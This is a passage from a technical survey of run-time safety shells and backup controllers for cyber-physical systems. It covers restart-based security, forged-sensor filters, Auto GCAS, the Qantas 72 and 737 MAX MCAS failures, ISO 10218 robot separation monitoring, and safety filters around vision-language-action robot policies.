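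The simulated intrusion only added arithmetic to the control loop, so the test shows that S3A detects longer running times, not that it detects real attacks. An attack that changed a single stored setting might not alter the timing. The computer sends the timing messages itself, so an attacker who reproduced their rhythm could evade this check. Mohan and colleagues got the narrow time range by disabling interrupts and reserving a processor core, which is easier for a small controller than for a robot that runs neural networks.

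The physical check can still catch an attack that evades the timing check, but only if designers have listed the danger involved. Stuxnet damaged motors by varying their speed, and a shell without a rule about such variations would not have stopped it.

### Keeping the backup out of reach

Early versions of Simplex ran the primary controller, the backup and the switch on one computer, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could change all three. Later designs, such as S3A, moved the backup and the switch to a separate processor. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, describes the same division in BlueBox, where a formally verified safety controller on isolated hardware can veto commands that would flip a vehicle or take it out of its permitted area.

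Engineers can also divide a single processor to create a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the device that the main operating system cannot read or change. *CyFence* (2025) uses one to secure controllers and lists ARM's TrustZone among the available implementations.

*Ringmaster* (2026) tests this kind of protection on a drone. Without it, any program on the drone's companion computer could take control of the autopilot or crash the drone. When the autopilot link, obstacle sensor and route planner were protected, the researchers could not make the drone hit an obstacle, even by exhausting the computer's resources or crashing its operating system. The protection has to include the link to the actuators, because an attacker who can command the motors directly can bypass the shell without altering it.

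Isolating two controllers does not make them independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared dependencies that designers still have to analyse, including sensors, power, processors, communication, memory and timing. For example, a backup controller in a protected part of the drone's processor still stops working if the processor loses power.

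### Restarting before the damage is done

A restart can remove malicious software without detecting it. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, restart the whole controller regularly and rely on the fact that physical systems take time to reach a dangerous state. Their cycle has four steps:

1. The controller reboots from read-only memory, with its network and other external connections switched off.
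2. The backup controls the machine while a second program calculates how long the machine could withstand the worst possible commands.
3. The program sends the next restart time to a separate hardware timer, which accepts one setting per cycle.
4. The connections reopen and the primary controller runs until the timer forces another reboot.

An attacker who takes over the whole computer cannot cancel the restart. The design assumes that the attacker takes control as soon as the connections open, so the machine stays safe if

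attack time + reboot time < drift time

Here the drift time is the longest the machine can run under worst-case commands with the backup still able to recover it. The full proof requires that no command sequence can break a safety rule before the reboot ends, and that the backup can then bring the machine into its recovery region without breaking a rule.

The condition is easy to calculate for the car approaching the wall. The worst command is full throttle, and it continues during the reboot because the actuators keep following their last command. If the car starts at speed v, T seconds of full throttle followed by full braking take 2·v·T + T² + v²/2 metres. With 8 metres available and a reboot time of 0.39 seconds, the results are:

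| Speed (m/s) | Drift time (s) | Longest attack time allowed (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 3.6 | 0.21 | None |

At 3.6 m/s the car could not survive the reboot, so the backup must keep control and slow the car before the connections reopen.

The reboot time of 0.39 seconds comes from a real controller that flew a laboratory helicopter with two fans on a pivoting arm. In Abdi's doctoral thesis (2019), the helicopter's longest drift time is 1.23 seconds. Subtracting the reboot leaves an attacker at most 0.84 seconds. Calculating the next restart takes about another 0.05 seconds, so the primary controller runs for at most 64 per cent of the cycle.

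The thesis also tests a version that uses TrustZone, in which the timer switches the processor to protected software in 12 microseconds instead of rebooting it. The table shows the average share of time the primary controller could run.

| Machine | Longest drift time | With reboots | With TrustZone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory helicopter | 1.23 s | 51.2% | 85.1% |
| Simulated warehouse heating | 6,235 s | 99.9% | 99.9% |

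TrustZone's advantage is larger than the helicopter figures indicate, because the TrustZone average also includes states in which the reboot version could not run the primary controller at all. However, TrustZone leaves malicious software in place, so the prototype also rebooted at random, about once in a thousand cycles.

The researchers attacked the helicopter by disabling its controller, corrupting the sensor values inside its software, and turning off the fans as soon as the connections opened. The helicopter never hit the surface below it. In the last test, though, it spent nearly all its time rebooting or recovering and made no progress along its path.

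A reboot does not repair the weakness that let the attacker in, so the same attack may succeed again in a later cycle. Abdi and colleagues show that restarting at fixed intervals, without the drift calculation, can increase the risk when attacks tend to succeed early or not at all, because each restart gives the attacker another early phase. With the drift calculation, a successful intrusion still cannot cause physical damage, provided the sensor signals are not jammed or forged.

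In simulations reported in *REPOSE* (2026), a restart brought the system back to safety but left some deviation from its ideal path, because the attack had filled the processor's fast memory with useless data. Clearing that memory too removed the deviation. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates simultaneous attacks on three connected subsystems whose average temperature must stay above a limit. Two recovered in 0.0116 seconds, but the third, which needed 0.140 seconds, did not recover, and the average fell below the limit. The timing condition therefore has to hold for connected machines together.

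### Readings that an attacker may have forged

A monitor that compares readings with a physical model detects crude forgeries, but an attacker who knows the model can keep the difference small. If a monitor predicts each position from the previous reading and tolerates an error of 5 centimetres, then at ten readings a second, forged positions could drift by half a metre every second without raising an alarm. Cumulative tests such as CUSUM reduce the drift but still miss deviations smaller than their allowance. Designers therefore have to add the largest error an attacker could hide to the safety margin.

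*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that does not rely on any single sensor. Suppose a car has two distance sensors, one of which may be under attack, and they read 8 and 12 metres. The filter cannot determine which reading is false, so it allows only commands that are safe at both distances. If a third sensor also reads 8 metres, the filter can discard the 12-metre reading, because no other sensor supports it.

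For a moving machine, the filter uses recent readings and commands. It checks every combination of sensors that could be uncompromised and looks for states that match their readings to within normal noise. It must then choose a command that is safe in all of those states. The number of combinations grows quickly, and there are 28 for eight readings of which two may be false.

Tan and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real drone that had to stay inside a fence. Their proof assumes that a safe command always exists, which they say is hard to verify in general. Under some attacks no safe command exists, because the plausible states require opposite commands. In those cases the drone received a command to stop moving, which is sensible for a hovering drone but not for an aeroplane.

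Once a monitor has identified a sensor giving false readings, the machine can use predictions instead. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a method that detects a mismatch between a drone's commands and its satellite-measured altitude, then replaces that altitude with estimates from a physical model and returns the drone to a safe height. These estimates drift, so they suit a quick landing better than a long flight.

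Sensors that check one another can all be wrong in the same way. If forged satellite signals shift a whole swarm of drones by the same amount, the distances between the drones still look correct. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) proposes giving some drones an independent absolute reference. In simulation, this kept those drones' position error to 0.45 metres. The others, which measured their distances from neighbouring drones, had an error of 0.56 metres.

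### Moving the target

Attackers need time to learn how a system works. Moving-target defence changes details of the system while it runs, so that what they learn goes out of date.

Potteiger, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Moving target defense for the security and resilience*, apply the idea to a car's emergency braking. Their software randomises how the controller's instructions, memory addresses and stored values appear inside the computer. An attack prepared for a different arrangement causes a program error, and a health monitor then starts a backup that brakes. They ran the controller on a real embedded computer connected to a simulated car. The protected car stopped in time in all three types of attack, whereas the unprotected car hit the vehicle ahead or left the road.

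Shuffling addresses alone lengthened the controller's running time by about 1 per cent, randomising instructions alone by about 28 per cent, and using all three methods by about 59 per cent. Even with all three, the controller's average time rose only from 0.14 to 0.22 milliseconds in a 100-millisecond cycle. The response time matters more, because an attack late in the controller's time slot delays the backup until the next cycle. In the meantime the car repeats its previous command, and at 20 m/s it travels 2 metres.

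Changing a plant's network addresses as a security measure can also disturb the plant, for example by delaying a valve command. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a shell around the address changes. Before each change, a learned model of a water treatment plant predicts the physical effect, and the shell blocks the change if a predicted tank level or the water's predicted acidity is outside its permitted range. The old addresses remain until existing connections finish.

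Across 50 runs modelled on a water treatment testbed, the defence cut the success rate of an attacker's attempts to map the network by 85 per cent, with no safety violations. The closest competing defence, which had no physical check, had five violations. However, a simpler scheme that changed addresses only when a threshold was crossed had only one. Zero violations in 50 runs is also consistent with a violation rate of up to 5.8 per cent. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues have not yet tested the system on physical plant hardware.

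### When safety and security conflict

A password on an emergency stop button keeps out intruders, but it also delays an operator whose colleague is caught in a machine. If a machine is safe when it stops, anyone present should be able to stop it easily, and only restarting it or changing its limits should require a login. A physical button restricts the stop command to people on site. Stopping should not be this easy on a ventilator or a flying drone, where cutting the power can kill. These machines need an emergency command that hands control to a verified backup instead.

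Attackers can also exploit the shell's caution. The secure filter may stop a drone because of one false reading, and under repeated attacks the laboratory helicopter stayed safe but was useless. Potteiger and colleagues note that an attacker with direct access to a program's execution could constantly force a switch to the backup. Such disruption may be all an attacker wants against a factory that loses money with every stoppage.

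An attacker can forge sensor readings to stop the plant or to hide a real danger, and the rule for combining sensors determines which is easier. If either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, the attacker can stop the plant by forging one reading but must forge both to hide a danger. If both sensors must agree, the reverse is true. With three sensors and a majority vote, either attack requires two forged readings. This helps only if the second reading is harder to forge than the first, which is a reason to use different types of sensors on separate connections.

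Protecting the shell against tampering also makes it harder to update. Abdi's design keeps the trusted software in read-only memory, which can be changed only with physical access while the machine is off. This stops attackers from altering the shell remotely, but it also delays repairs when engineers discover a weakness. After each repair, engineers must verify the software again before the machine returns to service.

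## Shells in aircraft

The best-documented shell in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which keeps fighter pilots from flying into the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16s in 2014, after nearly three decades of research with Lockheed Martin and NASA. The primary controller is the pilot, who may faint in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up.

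### A pull-up at the last moment

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues tell it, the turn became a dive, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had been repeating the same cycle throughout the flight:

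1. The system simulates its recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's present position, speed and attitude.
2. It compares the simulated path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path would cut into the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
4. It hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

This is an implicit safe set with one backup manoeuvre. A harder pull-up lets the system act later. If the roll and any change of speed are ignored, an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots loses about 140 metres while it pulls out at 5 g. At 2 g it would lose about 540 metres, so the shell would have to interrupt far more low-level flying.

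Auto GCAS has no sensor that detects the ground. It relies on satellite positioning and a stored map, and an error in either can make it miscalculate where the aircraft is relative to the terrain. It also depends on the aircraft's other electronics. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former instructor warned against blaming the January 2026 crash of an F-16 off Taiwan on its lack of Auto GCAS, because the system could not have acted if the mission computer that feeds it had failed.

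### Why preventing collisions comes third

The developers ranked "prevent collisions" below "do no harm" and "do not interfere". To do no harm, the system must stay inactive when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is already too high, and the pilot must be able to interrupt the manoeuvre. To avoid interfering, it must not activate during landings, and the pilot can turn it off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying.

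The ranking leaves gaps in protection. The system is inactive for landing, so it cannot help a pilot who is about to fly into a hillside on the approach to a runway. The developers accepted such gaps because a shell cannot protect pilots who distrust it.

The 1.5-second criterion for a justified pull-up comes from a 1995 study. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. In the 30-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 150 metres, so the pull-up may begin at up to roughly 300 metres above the ground.

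The rarity of real saves supports the pilot's prediction that a single false pull-up would lead colleagues to switch the system off. About 600 equipped aircraft have had 12 saves in 12 years, or very roughly one per 600 aircraft-years, so most pilots will never need the system. If each aircraft pulled up falsely just once a year, there would be about 600 false pull-ups for every real one.

### Counting the saves

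The latest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved by Auto GCAS, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, who was announcing a contract to equip Israel's F-16s with the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Earlier figures come from a Lockheed Martin post quoted by Defence Blog, an Air Force Research Laboratory article that dates the latest confirmed save to July 2020, and the laboratory's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

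| Date of count | Source | Pilots saved | F-16s saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Lockheed Martin, quoted by Defence Blog | 10 | 9 |
| After July 2020 | Air Force Research Laboratory, article | 11 | 10 |
| Undated | Air Force Research Laboratory, summary | 12 | 11 |
| December 2026 | Lockheed Martin Israel, reported by NEWSru.co.il | At least 13 | 12 |

The December figure matches the one in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated web page whose text dates from about 2019, so the company may be repeating an older total.

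Counting saves takes some judgement because a pilot might have recovered unaided. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot fainted in an F-16 without Auto GCAS, fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, and regained consciousness after repeated radio calls, in time to pull out. But Auto GCAS acts so late that few pilots could have recovered on their own after that point. Acting late limits nuisance activations and also makes the count of saves more believable.

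The share of accidents the system could prevent is less certain. The laboratory's summary attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and forecasts that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. Even 12 successes in 12 emergencies would be consistent with a true success rate of 78 per cent, and none of the counts is reported with the number of equipped aircraft that still hit the ground or the number of false pull-ups. The sources also disagree about the share of aircraft lost this way. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) gives 26 per cent of aircraft losses, which may include aircraft other than the F-16, while the laboratory's article gives roughly half of F-16 losses.

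Still, the Air Force put the system on the F-35 in 2019, and air forces are paying to add it to older aircraft. Taiwan's early F-16s have analogue flight controls, which the system was not built for, so engineers had to develop partly digital controls to replace them. Taiwan's defence minister promised in January 2026 to finish the installation by the end of 2027.

### The same idea in light aircraft

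NASA has adapted the system for light aircraft, which also sometimes crash into hills. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 situations, and the shell protected the aircraft in 98.5 per cent of them. They also calculated when the shell would have intervened on more than 8,000 recorded ordinary flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. It would have intervened unnecessarily on over 30 per cent of these flights, especially near airports. Practice landings and training for emergency landings would have triggered it.

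The protection rate is as good as the one claimed for the F-16, but few pilots would leave this version switched on. The team recommends further tuning.

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, describe few nuisance activations in 53 test flights with NASA's software connected to a commercial autopilot, though they also found critical deficiencies in the software. At the rate in the recorded flights, at least 0.8 an hour, they would have had about 50 unnecessary activations in their 61 flight hours. Differences in software version or settings, or in how the test pilots flew, might explain why they describe so few.

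LeClair and colleagues propose a way to certify such a system. They separate nuisance activations, in which the shell works as designed but acts too early, from erroneous ones, in which something such as a mistake in the terrain map makes it act for no good reason. They also borrow a measure from the systems that keep airliners from colliding in the air:

risk ratio = (collisions with the shell) / (collisions without it)

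The numerator includes collisions the shell was not designed to prevent, those where it acted but failed to prevent the collision, and those it caused. Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without a shell. With one, 10 of them still do because the system is inactive for landing, and 2 because the pull-up falls short. Another aircraft, which would otherwise have been safe, hits a hill because of a false activation. The ratio is 13/100, or 0.13.

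The proposed limits allow one erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 in cruise. American general aviation, which covers most private flying, had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours from all causes in the 2019 baseline year. If every such activation in cruise ended in a crash, the shell would about double the fatal accident rate. The proposal therefore relies on pilots to notice a false activation and disconnect the system. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to manage this in clear daylight but think it is harder in cloud, where they must cross-check their instruments first.

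### Qantas Flight 72

An erroneous activation can injure people on board, as happened on a Qantas Airbus A330 on 7 October 2008. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose dropped abruptly, and dropped again less than three minutes later. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011), at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many had not been wearing seat belts.

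The A330's flight control computers push the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes so large that the wing could stall. Three sensor channels measure this angle, and one had begun to send brief false spikes. The computers normally averaged two of the channels. To filter out spikes, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds if either channel strayed from the middle value of the three. But they accepted a second spike that arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the hold ended. Averaging a false reading of about 50 degrees with a true one of about 2 gives 26, far above the threshold for pushing the nose down.

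The shell first failed to detect its own faults, and the other failures followed from this. The protection intervened when the aircraft was nowhere near a stall, throwing people against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on the control stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

Airbus had taken care over redundancy, with three channels and a filter. The investigators knew of no other dive caused by this weakness in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Ordinary testing would have been unlikely to find it, but an engineer might have found it by asking which pattern of spikes could get through the filter.

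### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had a cruder weakness, in that its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could act on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Faulty readings from one sensor made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

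The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the control column felt near a stall. Boeing added MCAS to restore the feel that certification rules require. When the measured angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS could turn the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot trimmed the stabiliser back, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

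Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air accident (2019) found that a newly fitted sensor read 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who could not keep countering it. According to Ethiopia's final report (2022), the left sensor on the Ethiopian flight read about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. Ethiopian and American investigators disagree about why the left sensor failed.

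Every 737 MAX carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. Comparing the two could have revealed a fault, though not which sensor was wrong. Since the aircraft could fly without MCAS, the system could have been switched off whenever the sensors disagreed, with little loss. MCAS therefore failed to meet the same goal as the A330's protection, with much less excuse. It also broke the rule that an intervention must not create a new danger, because its commands could add up to more than the pilots could counteract with the control column.

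Boeing had also relied on pilots to stop a false activation and assumed they would do so within seconds. Yet the manuals given to the Lion Air crew did not mention MCAS, whereas Auto GCAS must notify the pilot when it takes control and when it gives control back. The redesign that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, approved in November 2020 compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also limits MCAS to one activation per event and keeps that activation weak enough for the pilot to overcome with the column alone.

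It seems fairer to call MCAS a badly designed shell than to say it was not a shell. It watched the aircraft's state and overrode the pilot when a measurement crossed a threshold, as a shell does. However, Boeing designed it to adjust the feel of the controls, and it had no defined safe set to keep the aircraft within. It was also part of the ordinary flight control software, with no separate layer to check it. But a definition narrow enough to exclude MCAS would make shells look safer than they are, since a function that fails badly can usually be shown to have lacked some feature of a proper shell. LeClair and colleagues treat MCAS as a badly designed shell in practice. From the FAA's review of the MAX, they conclude that showing how many collisions Auto GCAS prevents is not enough, and that developers must also look for the ones it could cause. They doubt that flight tests or simulator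 sessions can find these, and ask for large numbers of randomised simulations.

### Certifying what nobody can fully verify

In a passenger aircraft, a failure that would be catastrophic must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing cannot show that a large neural network meets this requirement. The standard ASTM F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, instead covers methods to "safely bound" the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. The complex function, which may be a learned controller, runs inside a Simplex-style structure with an added component that checks the incoming data. Developers then concentrate rigorous verification on the simpler parts.

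NASA's light-aircraft software follows this scheme, and the certification plan adds a layer by routing the shell's commands through the aircraft's certified autopilot, which has its own limits on how fast and how far it moves the controls. A faulty shell could therefore command the wrong climb or turn, but could not move the controls to their stops. LeClair and colleagues assign the shell's software the third of the five assurance levels in civil aviation, on the assumption that its worst failure is "hazardous" and not "catastrophic". The assigned level depends heavily on that assumption, as they partly concede when they describe how a false activation in cloud could escalate.

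The FAA sponsored the plan, but it is not FAA policy. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes software that has finished learning from software that keeps learning in service, and favours starting with uses where failure matters least. EASA, the European regulator, published its first proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in line with the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. EASA asks for evidence about the learned part itself, including its data and training, and treats protective measures around it as a way to deal with the remaining risk.

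So neither agency's general approach accepts a shell as a substitute for evidence about the controller. Hobbs and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about shells, similarly hold that developers need some confidence in the primary controller before run-time assurance adds more. This requirement removes part of the appeal of a black-box shell. It is reasonable after Qantas Flight 72, because a controller that rarely issues dangerous commands also rarely depends on the shell being right.

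### Learned controllers in the air

In the most prominent flights of learned controllers, a human has been the safety backup, whereas in Auto GCAS the human flies and the software is the backup. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2024 that AI agents had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights and had fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. In February 2026 a news digest from the AIAA (2026), the American aerospace engineers' society, relayed a report that AI aboard an experimental fighter had evaded a simulated missile.

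Successful flights like these provide evidence about the controller but little about the shell, which does not intervene while the controller behaves safely. Engineers from Collins Aerospace and Boeing came closer to testing a shell in 2022, when they reported flight tests of a collision-avoidance neural network running under run-time assurance. The F-16 tests by Singletary and colleagues challenged the shell more because the pilot kept pushing against its limits, but the primary controller was human. A harder trial would combine the two by flying a neural network trained to break the rules, much as Sha and colleagues invited their audience to sabotage the pendulum.

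## Shells in robots and road vehicles

The shell around an industrial robot may have to act whenever someone approaches, whereas most F-16 pilots will never need Auto GCAS. Engineers design such shells to ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO (2025) issued the current edition in February 2025 and moved into it most of the rules for workspaces that people and robots share, which had been in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed the new edition in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so regulators there presume that a robot built to it meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

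### Stopping an industrial robot

An emergency stop acts when a person presses a button, while a protective stop acts automatically, such as when a laser scanner detects somebody too close. The standard grades the reliability of these functions by performance levels, from a to e. According to IBF Solutions, the default is level d for a protective stop, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and the lower level c for an emergency stop. Designers may use other levels if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. After a stop, a robot can stay powered while a safety function checks that it does not move. This "monitored standstill" lets it resume work quickly once the person leaves.

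The new edition also addresses attacks on the shell. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies installing robots must now assess cyber threats and protect safety settings with checksums, numbers that change when the settings change. Without such protection, an intruder could shorten the distance at which the robot stops while everything else looked normal.

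### How far away a person must be

Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot may keep moving while people are far enough away for it to stop before they reach it. The formula for this distance used to be part of a supplementary specification and is now binding. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as

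S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The shell needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | Distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
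| Ss | Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m |
| C | Distance a body part can reach into the sensor's field before detection | Depends on the sensor |
| Zd, Zr | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Depend on the equipment |

The first three terms add up to 0.89 metres, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the person's walking. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.26 metres because the person and the robot both keep moving.

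This matters for cameras that find people with neural networks. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) reports the longest delays when the event to be detected came just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. The system does not stop the robot but slows it to a speed at which contact would stay within the standard's force and pressure limits. This shortened a screwing task by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment, but the work is a feasibility study and the system has no safety certification.

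A robot can also avoid stops by slowing gradually. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the inner field. When someone is between the two boundaries, the robot's speed is proportional to their distance from the inner boundary. If the boundaries were at 1 and 2 metres, the robot would run at half speed with a person 1.5 metres away.

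### What the worst-case assumption costs

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard monitoring module with safety filters that use the person's measured position, speed and acceleration. The module assumes that the person is always walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. With its settings, the robot may approach at 1 m/s only if the person is at least 1.48 metres away, and it must stop at 0.49 metres, even if the person is standing still.

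All the controllers faced the same recorded human movements in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds.

| Controller | Laps of the task | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard module | 41 | 100% |
| Filter that may leave the planned path freely | 994 | 62.9% |
| Filter that may leave the path only slightly and can slow down | 789 | 92.9% |

The first filter was the fastest, but it swung the arm into the operator's workspace to avoid collisions. The second was somewhat slower but far more accurate, and on these figures it did about 19 times as much work as the standard module.

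The gain depends on predicting how people move. In a test on a real robot, a person moved quickly towards the arm, which could not reverse fast enough, and the predicted distance fell below the required minimum of 0.25 metres while the arm was still approaching. Parma and colleagues describe their method as mathematically guaranteeing safety, but they assume that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot stops. They suggest a larger minimum distance, which would reduce the gain. The module's fixed 1.6 m/s is wasteful, but it does not require a camera to measure how a person is moving.

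Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a different way to avoid unnecessary slowdowns, using a thermal camera that could distinguish people from automated carts. Existing sensors cannot distinguish them, so the robot slows down for both. However, clothing weakens the heat signal, so the shell would have to treat every doubtful object as a person.

### Filters around learned robot policies

The first part of ISO 10218 excludes household robots and service robots that deal with the public, but developers hope to use learned controllers in homes and public places. The most general of these controllers are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" and output arm movements. Simplex designs for robots, such as SOTER and the delivery robot with two backups, switch to another controller, whereas most shells around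 vision-language-action models are safety filters.

*VLSA* (2025) placed a filter called AEGIS around vision-language-action (VLA) models and tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the robot. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test a filter that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter with moving obstacles.

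| Study | Collisions without the shell | Collisions with the shell | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | 82.9% | 31.1% | Higher with the shell |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% | 8.8% | Higher with the shell |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% without, 61.4% with |

A filter can improve task success because a collision often ruins the task. In the study with moving obstacles, the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without a collision rose from 29.4 to 50.4 per cent.

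These shells are still far less reliable than factories require. Even in the best of the three results, about one episode in eleven included a collision, whereas a level d protective stop must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Preventing accidents also does not ensure that the robot finishes its task. In *CarryOn* (2026), 6.1 per cent of episodes with the shield included a violation, compared with 37.7 per cent with an adapted version of the VLSA filter. But the robot completed its task without a violation in 25.6 per cent of episodes with the shield and 25.3 per cent without it, so the shield seems mostly to have turned accidents into unfinished tasks. In a simpler test, the researchers added an obstacle for a real robot that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. The robot finished without contact in none of 20 attempts without the shield and in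 all 20 with it. The result with the shield is consistent with a true success rate as low as 86 per cent.

Tasks sometimes go unfinished because the model keeps proposing a movement that the shell keeps correcting. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the term "shield collapse" for the extreme case, in which this disagreement stops all progress. It has the shield calculate corrections without applying them, then trains the model on those corrections. Neural Simplex retrains its controller for a similar reason. Retraining can reduce the disagreements, but the shell must keep running afterwards because the retrained model still has no proof of safety.

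### Rules that distances cannot express

Some rules for a robot arm are easy to write as functions for a filter. "Do not touch the vase" can be written using the distance from the nearest part of the arm to the vase, "stay below 250 millimetres per second" limits a speed, and "keep the cup upright" limits an angle.

"Do not put the knife near the child" is harder to enforce than an ordinary distance rule. A filter could keep the knife a metre from any child, but only if the shell can recognise the knife and the child and somebody has decided what "near" means. Distance also captures only part of the danger. A knife on a low table 2 metres from a toddler is dangerous because the toddler can walk to it, while a knife on a high shelf half a metre away may be safe. The danger depends on what the child can reach and do after the robot has let go, which the arm's movements do not determine.

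Designers can replace such a rule with a stricter geometric one, for example that the robot may put knives down only in a closed drawer. The filter can enforce this, but it will also refuse some harmless requests. The remaining risk is that the filter classifies a knife as a spoon and so fails to protect a child from it.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters learned from rules stated in words, some about collisions and others about the order of the robot's actions. It compares a separate filter for each rule with one general filter for all rules, on 50 scenes per task. Both reduced collisions. Filters that received the true positions of objects completed more tasks than filters that worked from camera images, with similar or fewer collisions. With camera images, collision rates remained high on two tasks, one involving grabbing and the other wiping.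 Even rules that only forbid collisions therefore remain difficult to enforce, because the filter has to find the objects before it can avoid them.

### A distance rule for road vehicles

Cars have their own version of the separation formula. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. Its rule for following another car is the formula from the truck platoon described earlier, with a minimum of zero:

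d = max(0, v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)²/(2·b) - w²/(2·c))

As before, v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is its highest acceleration before it reacts, b is its weakest braking, and c is the front car's strongest braking. If the gap is shorter than d, the rear car must brake at b or harder until the gap is at least d again.

As the word "responsibility" suggests, the guarantee is limited. If every driver follows the rules, which also cover sideways distance and right of way, nobody crashes. A car that obeys them can still be in a crash caused by a driver who does not, and the rules can then be used to identify who broke them.

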